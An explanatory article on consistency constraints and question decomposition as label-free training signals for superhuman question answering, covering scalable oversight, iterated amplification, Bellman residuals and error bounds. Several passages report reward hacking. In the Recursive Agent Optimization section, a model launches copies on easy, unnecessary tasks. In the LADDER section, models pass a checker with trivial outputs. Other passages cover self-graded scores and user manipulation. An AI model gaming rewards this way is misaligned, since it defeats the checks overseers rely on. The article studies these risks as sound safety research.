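# Local consistency constraints as a training signal for superhuman question answering

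## What is a local consistency constraint, and why use one?

A local consistency constraint is a rule that the correct answers to a small set of related questions must satisfy, whatever those answers are. For example, the probability that it will rain tomorrow and the probability that it will not must add up to 1, and a person can check this without knowing anything about the weather. AI safety researchers use these constraints to test AI systems, and increasingly to train them, on superhuman question answering, which means answering questions whose answers people cannot reliably check directly. The correct answer to a question is called its ground truth, whether or not anyone knows it. A set of answers that breaks a constraint is called a violation, and so is the amount by which it breaks the constraint. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain has a violation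 of 20 percentage points.

### Where labels and judges run out

Developers usually train a language model to answer questions in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect questions with answers and adjust the model to give those answers more often. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and a reward function scores it. The function may be a program that runs code against tests, or a second model trained on human preferences. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for consistency as a training goal, notes that both methods score one answer at a time, without regard to the model's other answers. Both methods also require someone or something that can tell a good answer from a bad one.

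That stops being possible once the model is better at the task than whoever grades its work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. People can still write labels then, but the labels are poor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can learn to copy mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit flaws in human feedback. Automatic checkers help with formal proofs and code, but few other subjects have them. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute, says that under business as usual, developers train on tasks that have verifiers, use the model on tasks that don't, and hope it works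 out.

### The general form

Consistency constraints need no label for any single question. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in its general form. Take some questions x₁, …, xₙ with ground truths y₁, …, yₙ. A constraint consists of a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, chosen so that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

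People must be able to verify whether P and Q hold, but nobody has to know the y's. Suppose a model f answers the same questions. If every answer f(xᵢ) were correct, the answers would satisfy Q, because the ground truths do. So if the questions satisfy P and the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong, though the violation doesn't show which.

In their example, before the 2026 football World Cup starts, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning it. A team must get through the group stage to win, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through. If it gives 40%, the two estimates are inconsistent. Someone who has never watched a match can see this, but can't tell whether the model overrated Argentina's chance of winning the tournament, underrated its chance of getting through the group stage, or both.

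"Wrong" needs a careful definition when the answers are probabilities. A yes-or-no question resolves to 1 or 0, so in a sense every forecast of 50% is wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore require a constraint to hold for every possible combination of outcomes, and also for the forecasts of an ideal forecaster who accounts properly for uncertainty. Such a forecaster might say 50% and 90%, or 5% and 60%, but never 50% and 40%.

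A single violation of a consistency constraint can show that a model has made an error, but passing every check is only weak evidence that its answers are correct. Fluri and his co-authors mostly use constraints that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will miss errors that looser constraints might have caught. Even strict constraints can flag false errors when questions are worded imprecisely, since two supposed paraphrases may allow different readings. Paleka and colleagues generate related questions with a language model, then use another model call to discard sets that do not fit the intended pattern, such as those with a "negation" whose detailed terms are not quite the opposite of the original's.

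*Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, a companion post to the 2023 paper of the same title, gives two conditions for using the approach: people find the model's outputs hard to verify, and some check could prove those outputs wrong. It also helps if the answer can take many values. Two chess programs that rate a position quite differently may still recommend the same move, so comparing their moves can hide a disagreement that comparing their winning probabilities would reveal.

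### The main families

Most of the constraints in the literature belong to a handful of families.

| Family | How the questions are related | What the answers must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same question in different words | The answers are equal | Two wordings of "Will Cavendish bananas fall below half of world banana exports by 2035?" |
| Negation | One event is the opposite of the other | The probabilities sum to 1 | More than half of the US Senate in 2035 are women; half or fewer are |
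| Implication | One event cannot happen without the other | The probability of the first is no higher than that of the second | Winning the World Cup; surviving the group stage |
| Monotonicity | The same quantity at successive dates | The answers move in one direction only | How many people will have climbed Everest by 2028, and by 2032 |
| Decomposition | One question splits into several | The answer follows from the sub-answers | The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A |

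The rules need not involve probabilities. Wen and colleagues use the rules that two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be right, and that if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. The families also differ in how tightly they constrain a model's answers. Paraphrase and negation are equations, so any discrepancy is a violation. Implication is an inequality, which a model can satisfy by a wide margin and still be badly mistaken.

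Decomposition has the most structure. Suppose the question is whether a company will launch its new rocket this year, and a great deal hangs on whether the regulator grants a licence. Writing F for the model's forecast, A for the launch and B for the licence, the rule (one of ten that Paleka and colleagues use) is

F(A) = F(A given B) · F(B) + F(A given not B) · (1 − F(B)).

Suppose the model gives the licence a 60% chance, a launch with the licence 70%, and a launch without it 5%. Together, these answers imply a 44% chance of a launch (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05). If the model answers 60% when asked directly about the launch, that is 16 points higher than its other answers imply.

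Sub-questions can have sub-questions of their own. The licence may depend on an environmental review, and the review on a handful of facts about the site. Together the questions form a question tree, which ends in base questions that someone can answer or check without splitting them further. A combining rule turns the answers to sub-questions into an answer to the question above them. For the rocket, the rule is arithmetic. For a question such as whether a contract is enforceable, the model may have to combine the answers using its own judgement, which can introduce more mistakes. Each branching in the tree gives one local constraint. These constraints closely resemble the Bellman equation of reinforcement learning, which ties the value of a situation to the value of what follows it.

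Software engineers used this idea earlier. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed testing programs through relations between several runs when nobody can practically determine the right output. For example, a person cannot easily confirm that a program has found the shortest route from x to y through a large network. But if the reported route passes through v, the person can run the program again from x to v and from v to y, and the two distances must add up to the original one. *PSALM* (2025) describes how a tester can check a sine routine by comparing its outputs for x, y, x + y, 90° − x and 90° − y, without knowing the right value of any of them. Fluri and colleagues call their method an instance of metamorphic testing, but say that it differs in aiming at questions whose ground truth is beyond human knowledge rather than merely hard to obtain.

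### Why "local"

Each of these checks involves only a few questions, two for a negation and four for the rocket example. But with just 20 possible events, there are more than a million questions about whether all the events in a given group will happen, and each additional event doubles that number. No one can ask a model all the possible questions, let alone compare every pair of answers.

The term "local consistency" comes from constraint satisfaction, the branch of computer science that deals with finding values for many variables under many restrictions. In *From local to global consistency*, Dechter (1992) worked out how much local checking is enough to guarantee that everything fits together. Checking only a few claims at a time is not enough in general. For example, suppose that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cai, and Cai is older than Ann. Any two of these claims can be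 true together, but all three cannot. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that such sets can be arbitrarily large. An earlier version, *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026), shows that verifying the consistency of a whole collection takes exponentially many queries in the worst case.

It can also be hard to tell which questions belong together. *Learning the smooth prior*, by Irving, Shah and Hubinger, discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to price, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. Someone who asks an AI system about stimulus in one conversation and wages in another may get a yes both times and never notice the conflict, because nobody asked how supply responds to price. According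 to UK AISI's research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, short problems have obvious variants to check against, but for most questions the model would have to discover for itself which others bear on the answer.

### Agreement with oneself on one question

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Many methods therefore ask a question several times, say 20, and trust the most common answer. But a model that has learned a popular misconception from its training data may well repeat it all 20 times. A local consistency constraint compares answers to different questions, so it may reveal that the misconception contradicts another of the model's answers, though this is not guaranteed.

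"Self-consistency" can mean two things. Pres and colleagues use it for relations between answers to different inputs, whereas Fluri and colleagues call a model "self-inconsistent" when repeated calls on a single input contradict each other. To keep random variation out of their forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues ask each question several times and compare the median answer with the answers to related questions. Agreement between models is separate from both, and *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a signal based on how improbable one model's answer is under another model.

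### Testing, correcting and training

A constraint can be used to test a model without changing it. The tester starts from a question, generates related ones, and asks the model each one separately, because a model that saw both a question and its negation could simply make its answers match. The tester then computes the violation. This is useful for forecasts because violations can be computed before the outcomes are known. The usual measure of a forecaster, the Brier score, can only be computed afterwards. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built on questions about events up to 2028,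 and anyone can compute a model's violations on them today, years before the Brier scores are available.

Constraints can also be used to correct answers when a question is asked. Paleka and colleagues built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that puts related questions to an existing forecaster and then replaces its probabilities with consistent ones. For sets of written claims, He and colleagues use a language model to check whether groups of claims are compatible, narrow each conflict down to a minimal group that cannot all be true, and delete a few claims to resolve every conflict they find. Neither procedure changes the model's weights, so the next user's question goes to the same flawed model.

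Training changes the weights. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, define consistency training as any procedure that encourages similar outputs across related inputs or sampling procedures without labelled target outputs, a definition that takes in repeated samples as well as related questions. Pres and colleagues write the goal in a form that fits any constraint. Let φ be 0 when a set of answers satisfies the constraint and −1 when it does not. Training then maximises

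L + λ · (average of φ),

where L measures performance on ordinary labelled or rewarded examples and λ sets how much consistency counts. They keep L in order to rule out trivial solutions. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies paraphrase, negation and implication perfectly, and even the rocket equation, and it is useless.

Wen and colleagues don't use L. They search for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that break as few logical rules as possible, then train the model on those labels. In this method, the predictability requirement allows the trivial solution, because labels are easy to predict when every example has the same one. The logical rules are meant to prevent this.

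A tester only needs to find that a model's answers are inconsistent, but anyone who corrects or trains the model also has to decide which answer to change. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup but only a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. Lowering the first figure to 40%, raising the second to 50%, or setting both to 45% would all satisfy the constraint, which doesn't determine which of these is best. When a question is decomposed, there is sometimes a reason to choose. If the sub-questions are easier than the original question, their answers deserve more trust, so the answer to the original question should be changed to fit them.

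## How can answers to sub-questions serve as a training target?

Reinforcement learning has long trained programs on their own estimates, using an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. The equation concerns an agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards on the way. A state is the agent's current situation, such as a position in a board game. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The Bellman equation is

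V(s) = the largest value, over the available actions, of r + γ · V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward for an action and s′ is the state it leads to. If chance affects what comes next, the equation uses averages.

Suppose a program in a treasure-hunting game reaches a fork, and γ is 0.9. The left path pays 2 coins at once and leads to a room that the program values at 5. The right path pays nothing and leads to a room that it values at 8. Going left is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and going right is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the fork should be worth 7.2. If the program values the fork at 9, that is 1.8 higher than its estimates for the rooms imply. Anyone can work this out without finishing the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls the equation a "one-step consistency condition" that replaces reasoning about the whole future.

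The program can now lower its estimate for the fork from 9 towards 7.2, a step known as a backup. The new estimate still depends on guesses about the two rooms, which depend on guesses about the rooms beyond them. A value depends on the reward alone only where the game ends. Over many backups, information from those endings spreads back to the earlier states.

### From states to questions

A question tree has much the same shape.

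| Reinforcement learning | Question answering |
|---|---|
| State | Question |
| Successor states | Sub-questions |
| Value function, which estimates the value of any state | Answering model, which answers any question directly |
| Backup, which computes a state's value from what follows | Combining rule, which computes an answer from the sub-answers |
| Reward at the end of the game | Answer to a base question |
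| Bellman error | Residual |

Write A(q) for the model's direct answer to a question q, and C for the combining rule. If q splits into sub-questions q₁, …, qₖ, the residual is the distance between

A(q) and C(q, A(q₁), …, A(qₖ)).

For numerical answers, the distance between two answers is the ordinary difference. For multiple-choice answers, it can be 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For answers written as paragraphs of prose, a person or a model has to judge whether they agree, and that judgement can also be wrong.

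The analogy is loose in places. The Bellman equation picks out the best action, but there is no best way to split a question, because every valid split should lead to the same answer. Each split therefore gives a separate check. Rewards can arrive at every step of a game, whereas a question tree gets most of its facts from the base questions. Discounting shrinks an error at each backup, but it has no counterpart in a question tree, where the combining rule may pass errors up at full size or add them together.

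Training on the residual works as follows:

1. Sample a question.
2. Split it into sub-questions.
3. Have the current model answer each sub-question separately.
4. Combine the sub-answers.
5. Adjust the model so that its direct answer to the original question moves towards the combined one.
6. Repeat with other questions, including the sub-questions themselves.

For example, suppose a model outputs 24 when asked how many prime numbers are below 100. Asked separately, it outputs 15 for those below 50 and 10 for those between 50 and 100. The combining rule is addition, so the target is 25 and the residual is 1. Training moves the direct answer from 24 towards 25, the correct count, without requiring anyone to know it.

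The question about primes below 50 can also be split, into those below 25 (9) and those between 25 and 50 (6). Repeated splitting leads to base questions, such as whether 91 is prime, which a short program can answer. The method can also extend to larger questions. Once the model reliably answers that there are 25 primes below 100, it can use that answer to help count the primes below 200.

### Which answers should move?

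The training loop above changes only the direct answer and treats the combined answer as a fixed target, even though the same model produced its parts. Temporal-difference learning, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods, also treats the value of the next state as fixed. *Dual RL* (2023) calls this a semi-gradient method, because it ignores half of the effect that changing the model has on the residual. The target is fixed only for the current step, since changing the model's weights to improve one answer can also change its other answers, and therefore the next target.

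The alternative is to penalise the residual itself and let both sides move. In the primes example, the quantity to minimise would be

(A(below 100) − A(below 50) − A(50 to 100))².

The direct answer, 24, is less than the sum of the sub-answers, 15 and 10. Gradient descent changes each number in whichever direction reduces the penalty, so it raises the 24 and lowers both the 15 and the 10. If all three move by the same amount, they end at 24⅓, 14⅔ and 9⅔. These answers are consistent but all wrong, whereas two of the three were right before training. A model restricted to whole numbers might settle on 24 = 14 + 10, which has a residual of zero, just like the correct 25 = 15 + 10.

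Researchers in reinforcement learning have compared the two approaches since Baird and colleagues proposed gradient descent on the squared Bellman error. According to *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026), this was meant to guarantee that learning converges, meaning that the estimates eventually settle. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that semi-gradient methods are fast but may never settle, while methods that move both sides settle but are slow. Baird also suggested mixing the two, using a number between 0 and 1 to set how far the second side moves.

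Value estimates that settle down can still be wrong, however. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes their bias as a major flaw of minimising the squared residual this way. The bias arises when the next state is random, because a sampled next state may be better or worse than average, and squaring the residual counts that variation as error. The program can then reduce its penalty by rating good and bad next states as more alike than they are, much as the 15 and the 10 were changed to fit the 24.

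Fixed targets have the opposite weakness. Suppose the model correctly says there are 25 primes below 100, but mistakes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime and so counts 11 between 50 and 100. The target becomes 26, and training replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. So fixed targets help only when the sub-answers are more reliable than the direct answer.

### Iterated amplification

The fullest statement of the idea is *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which proposed iterated amplification. The method is meant to provide a training signal for tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Finding out which design works better could take ten years. Developers could use a quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that maximises it may learn to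 manipulate the users.

Amplification means answering a question by splitting it into sub-questions and calling the current model on each one. A person given a question writes a fixed number of sub-questions, seeing the model's answer to each before writing the next, and then writes a final answer. The model is trained to give that final answer without the sub-questions. At first the model answers at random, so it can only learn what the person can answer alone. Its answers to those simple questions then help the person answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would say.

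People are too slow and expensive to do this for every training question, so a second model learns to imitate them. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The person answers some questions with the main model's help, and the program records every sub-question and final answer.
2. The second model learns to predict the person's choices.
3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions, again with the main model's help.
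4. The main model learns to give those answers directly.

The fourth process uses fixed targets. For extra stability, the sub-answers come from a running average of the main model over about 1,000 batches of training data, not from its latest version. Christiano and his co-authors compare this averaged model to the slowly changing "target network" in Q-learning, a method based on the Bellman equation.

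They tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The question of where an item is after 40 shuffles splits into where it is after 20 and where an item in that position would be after another 20. The base question is where a single shuffle sends an item. In another task, the model adds up a function's values over every six-digit binary string that matches a pattern with some digits left open. The two sub-questions are the total with the first open digit set to 0 and the total with it set to 1, and the answer is their sum. The other three tasks were evaluating chains of variable definitions, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding which label belongs to a group of connected points.

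The network task shows that a combining rule doesn't have to compute the answer outright. To find the first step on the shortest route from x to y, the procedure takes the model's current guess and a random neighbour of x, uses the model to estimate how far each is from y, and keeps the closer one. The model can learn from this procedure even if it improves on the guess only some of the time.

Amplification worked on all five tasks, and training was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning on the true answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, depending on the task, and about twice as much computation per question. In the shuffling task, the model was always somewhat less accurate than the combined answers it learned from. The combined answers were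 slightly less accurate than the model's answers one level down, because each combined answer needed several correct sub-answers.

The experiments were run under favourable conditions. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, so every split followed a sound rule. The base questions always received correct answers from outside the model. When sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, the algorithm could return a question mark instead of a guess. The experiments showed that a model can learn stably from its own combined answers in this setting. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not show whether people can usefully split interesting real-world questions.

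For real questions, the person combining the sub-answers also has to decide what counts as a good answer. Comparing transit designs, for example, means deciding how much usefulness is worth a given cost and which risks are acceptable. In iterated amplification, the model is supposed to learn these judgements from how the person combines sub-answers, rather than from an explicit reward function. If the person weighs the considerations badly, the model can learn to match the result exactly, and the residual will not reveal the problem.

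The main model can learn from the person and their assistants by copying their answer. It can also propose its own answer and receive a reward based on how good they judge it to be, an option William_S (2019) explores in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, worried that long training would eventually turn up a bad answer that the judges rate highly, and then make the model more likely to repeat it. William_S agreed, and thought his version of imitation had the same problem, since it also searched for the answer with the highest rating. In debate, a related proposal, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them.

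### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

By October 2017, Christiano had already compared amplification with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (reposted as paulfchristiano, 2019). AlphaGo Zero learns to predict from a board position which move it will end up choosing and who will win. Before each move, it uses these predictions to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the initial prediction, so training shifts the prediction towards the search's choice. Better predictions then make the next search stronger.

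Amplification splits a question into parts and answers them, which serves the same purpose as search in Go. Both methods use a slow procedure to improve on the model's quick answer, then train the model to give the improved answer quickly. Both also aim for a fixed point, a set of answers that training leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, a Go model would immediately pick the move its search would choose. A question-answering model's direct answers would all match the ones combined from sub-answers, so every residual would be zero.

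Christiano was interested in this for safety reasons. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and it is unclear where to get one that captures what people care about. A method that starts from a well-behaved model and repeatedly improves it might not need a reward function. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* concedes that searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not keep a model well-behaved, but suggests that letting the model "think longer" might.

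In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected that in Go "eventually someone actually wins the game", which stops the program's predictions from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Steiner then realised that the tree in the analogy was a tree of sub-questions, which he said made the comparison a lot tighter. Gurkenglas asked whether amplification isn't grounded too, since the person at the bottom of the tree has no model left to consult. Steiner accepted this for collecting training data, but pointed out that even a game between players making random moves has a winner, a signal that a question-answering model doesn't get.

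Both commenters have a point. A question tree is connected to the outside world through its base questions and whatever the person knows. But a finished game has a result that scores the whole sequence of moves, however badly the program evaluated the positions along the way. When nobody can check the answer to the top question, that answer may never be scored, and correct base answers have to reach it through every combining step in between. Christiano and colleagues make a similar distinction in the 2018 paper, where they describe the training of programs like AlphaGo Zero as closely analogous to the Bellman update and say that amplification differs mainly in having no external objective.

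### Where recent methods get their reward

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to break up problems, and most have kept an external check on the results. In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a model wrote simpler variants of integrals it could not solve, then simpler variants of those, and was trained on the variants by reinforcement learning. The external check was a program that compared each solution with numerical integration over short intervals around five random points, accepting a relative difference of up to 1%.

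A Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 1% to 82% on 100 undergraduate integrals after training with about 500 variants of each of 10 problems. Without the variants, its accuracy never passed 3% and later fell to zero. A model with 7 billion parameters rose from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a competition in solving integrals. It reached 90% after extra training on variants of the exam questions it had missed, but for this score, a question counted as solved if the model found a correct solution at any point in that training.

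LADDER uses the easier variants of a problem only as practice and never combines their answers. For example, the integral of 1/x² does not give the integral of the complicated fraction it came from. The numerical check serves the same purpose as agreement between answers would in amplification. It also needed filters, which the researchers added after models in early runs passed it with trivial outputs such as the integral sign itself.

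In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model to hand parts of a task to new copies of itself, which can do the same. Each copy earns a reward for completing its own task and, in some runs, a bonus for the success of the copies it launched. In a crafting game, where a program can verify every item, their model solved 88% of hard tasks after training only on medium ones, while a model working alone solved 20%. On 50 questions that needed a chain of web searches, their model succeeded 40% of the time and the model working alone 24%. The final answers to those questions were known, but the model wrote the sub-questions itself, so another language model judged the answers to them.

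A model that chooses its own sub-questions can cheat. When Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of copies that succeeded instead of the proportion, the model launched more and more copies on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps. Training on the residual has a similar loophole. A model could split "How many primes are there below 100?" into the same question and "How many primes are there between 100 and 100?", and the answers would always agree.

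The problem is harder when a model also grades the sub-tasks it invents. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a list of weighted success criteria before it delegates a sub-task, then scores the result against that list. The same model produces both the criteria and the work, so rewarding them together could raise the scores without improving the work. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the criteria separately, so that they rank attempts an outside verifier or judge marked as successful above those it marked as failures. Their method beat earlier recursive agents by an average of 5 points on one benchmark and 13 on another.

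Two other projects rely on known answers. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to ask itself sub-questions about an image, but the reward requires a correct final answer. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write helpful sub-questions, using a dataset that pairs every question with its answer. Both methods show that models can learn to divide up problems, but neither shows what would happen if nobody could check the result.

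### Training on the combined answer

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to iterated amplification. Its model first learns simple problems from correct answers. It then answers the parts of harder problems, a rule combines those answers, and the model trains on the result as its target for the whole problem. This training uses no correct answers to the harder problems, but the ways of splitting them and the combining rules come from outside the model.

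Shin and his co-authors also work out when such a target is better than the model's direct answer. Let ε be the share of problems where the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ the share where the combining rule would give a wrong answer even if every part were right. The combined answers are more accurate than the direct ones whenever

ε + ξ < the error rate of the direct answers.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a wrong part does not always lead to a wrong total.

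In one experiment, a small model learned to find routes through single rooms, then trained on routes through chains of rooms that grew by one room per round. A model that started at 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended up averaging 81% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms. A model that started at 79.9% ended up averaging 19%, because one wrong turn makes the whole route wrong.

A second experiment used a faulty combining rule that split long numbers into blocks, added the matching blocks, and wrote the results side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, which splits into 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 and gives 3377. But for 1160 + 2245, the second pair of blocks adds up to 105, so the rule gives 33105 instead of 3405. Training on these answers helped at first and then made the model worse. When the researchers filtered out sums with a carry between blocks, the model kept improving and learned to solve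 test sums of the kind they had filtered out.

Filtering did not help in a third experiment, where the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The combining rule took the longer of the runs found in the two halves, so it missed any longer run that spanned both. Although many of the answers the model trained on were correct, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on strings where joining the halves made a run three symbols longer than any run in either half.

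The approach also helped language models on more realistic tasks, including questions that take several steps, such as "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model answers who issued it (George III), then when he died (1820), and learns to give 1820 directly from a set of passages. In the first round, only 45% of the combined answers were correct for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 65% for one with 9 billion. Both models still improved, though the smaller one gained less. Training them on their own direct answers made little difference. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that training a model on its own direct answers can work on some arithmetic and maze problems if the difficulty rises gradually and filters remove suspect answers, but also warns of an "error avalanche" when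 wrong answers build up.

Combined answers can also prepare a model for training with an external reward. Shin and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a task that required applying five operations in a row to a string of text. The model never produced a correct result, so it received no reward and learned nothing. After brief training on combined answers, only 77% of which were correct, the model succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to work, and it then improved steadily.

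## If every check passes, is the answer correct?

A model can pass every check and still be wrong. Failed checks are more informative, because they set a minimum on the size of the error. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1 + d. An ideal forecaster's probabilities would add up to 1, so the errors in the two forecasts add up to d, and at least one of them must be d/2 or larger. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, at least one of those forecasts is off by 10 percentage points or more.

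The same reasoning covers questions that split into parts. If a direct answer differs by R from the sum of k sub-answers, at least one of the k + 1 answers is off by R/(k + 1) or more. In the earlier example, a model counted 24 primes below 100, but 15 below 50 and 10 between 50 and 100. Here R is 1 and k is 2, so at least one of the three answers is off by a third or more, and since counts are whole numbers, by at least 1.

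The true errors can be much larger than this minimum. Suppose the ideal forecast for rain is 20%. Someone who says 90% for rain and 30% for no rain also has a violation of 20 points, but the two forecasts are off by 70 and 50 points. Someone who says 90% and 10% has no violation but is off by 70 points on both.

Finding one violation is also much easier than ruling out all of them. Fluri and colleagues point out that for most properties, it is hard to prove that a model is consistent on every input.

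### When passing every check is enough

Passing every check does guarantee a correct answer if the question tree meets four conditions:

1. No question depends on itself, directly or through its sub-questions, and every line of sub-questions ends in a base question.
2. The answers to all the base questions are correct.
3. The combining rule is correct, so correct sub-answers always produce a correct answer to the question above them.
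4. Wherever a question splits, the model's direct answer equals the combined one.

The proof is by induction from the bottom of the tree. The base answers are correct by the second condition. A question that splits only into base questions therefore has correct sub-answers, so its combined answer is correct, and so is its direct answer, which matches the combined one. The same argument applies at each higher level, up to the top. The proof doesn't require anyone to know the top answer in advance.

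Each condition matters. For example, if a model gets a base question wrong by treating 1 as a prime number, it will count 10 primes below 25, 16 below 50 and 26 below 100. These totals agree with each other, but each is 1 too high.

A faulty combining rule can be worse, because it may penalise the right answer. Suppose 12 people in an office speak French, 9 speak German and 5 speak both. Then 16 people speak at least one of the languages. If the rule adds 12 and 9, a model that answers 21 passes the check and a model that answers 16 fails it. If the rule is sound but the model fails a check at one question, its answer to that question could be anything, and so could all the answers above it.

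When claims depend on each other in a cycle, many wrong sets of answers can pass every check. Suppose studies X and Y each rely on the other's data, so each is sound only if the other is. "Both are sound" passes the check, and so does "neither is sound". With 20 separate pairs like this, more than a million sets of answers pass every check, and only one is entirely correct.

States in a game can form cycles too, since a player can walk back and forth between two rooms, but discounting keeps this from making the Bellman equation ambiguous. If neither room gives any reward and γ is 0.9, each room's value must be 0.9 times the other's, so both values must be zero. Without discounting, any two equal values would pass the check. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger et al., 2022) shows more generally that if the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, every value is correct.

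### How small residuals add up

A trained model's residuals are rarely all exactly zero. Suppose that every base answer is correct, every question splits into b sub-questions, the combining rule adds up the sub-answers, and no residual is larger than ε. Write E(h) for the largest possible error in an answer h levels above the base questions. An answer can differ by ε from its combined answer, which can contain the full errors of b sub-answers. So

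E(h) ≤ ε + b · E(h − 1), with E(0) = 0.

Applying this repeatedly, from the base questions up to a top question at depth d, gives

E(d) ≤ ε · (1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1)) = ε · (b^d − 1)/(b − 1).

With two sub-questions per question, a depth of 10 and residuals of 0.001, the error at the top can reach 1.023. The tree contains 1,023 questions that split, and each can contribute its full 0.001. If the top answer is a probability, this limit rules nothing out, because the error in a probability can't exceed 1.

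This is the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, many would cancel, and the typical error at the top would be about 0.03. But all the answers come from one model, which may well err in the same direction each time.

The combining rule makes a large difference to how much the error grows. If it averages the sub-answers instead of summing them, each level adds at most one more ε. The earlier rocket example falls between averaging and summing. If the forecasts for the licence, for a launch with it and for a launch without it are each 1 percentage point too high, the combined forecast is 1.65 points too high.

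The Bellman equation uses discounted averages, so the largest error E satisfies E ≤ ε + γE and therefore can't exceed ε/(1 − γ), however long the game lasts. The table shows the largest possible error at the top when no residual exceeds 0.001.

| How sub-answers combine | Depth 10 | Depth 30 | Any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two | 1.023 | About 1,074,000 | No limit |
| Average | 0.010 | 0.030 | No limit |
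| Average, discounted by 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.0096 | 0.010 |

Even with discounting, the limit on the error can be loose. Fujimoto and colleagues show that with a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in reinforcement learning, an average residual of 1 is compatible with an average error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

### One bad step among a billion

The argument so far assumes that someone checks every question in the tree. In a large tree, testers can check only a sample, and a single missed failure can change the top answer.

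Suppose a contract is valid only if 1,024 separate conditions all hold, and a binary tree of depth 10 splits the question of validity into those conditions. All the conditions hold, but at one question the model receives two correct yeses and answers no. Every question above it then has a no among its sub-answers and gets a no consistent with them, so the final answer is wrong even though only one split violates the constraint. A tester who checks 100 of the 1,023 splits at random has less than a 10% chance of finding the bad one. At depth 30 there are 1,073,741,823 splits, and even a million random checks have less than a 0.1% chance.

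Random checks give a good estimate of how common violations are. If 3,000 checks all pass, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the splits are faulty. In the tree of depth 30, though, 0.1% of the splits is more than a million.

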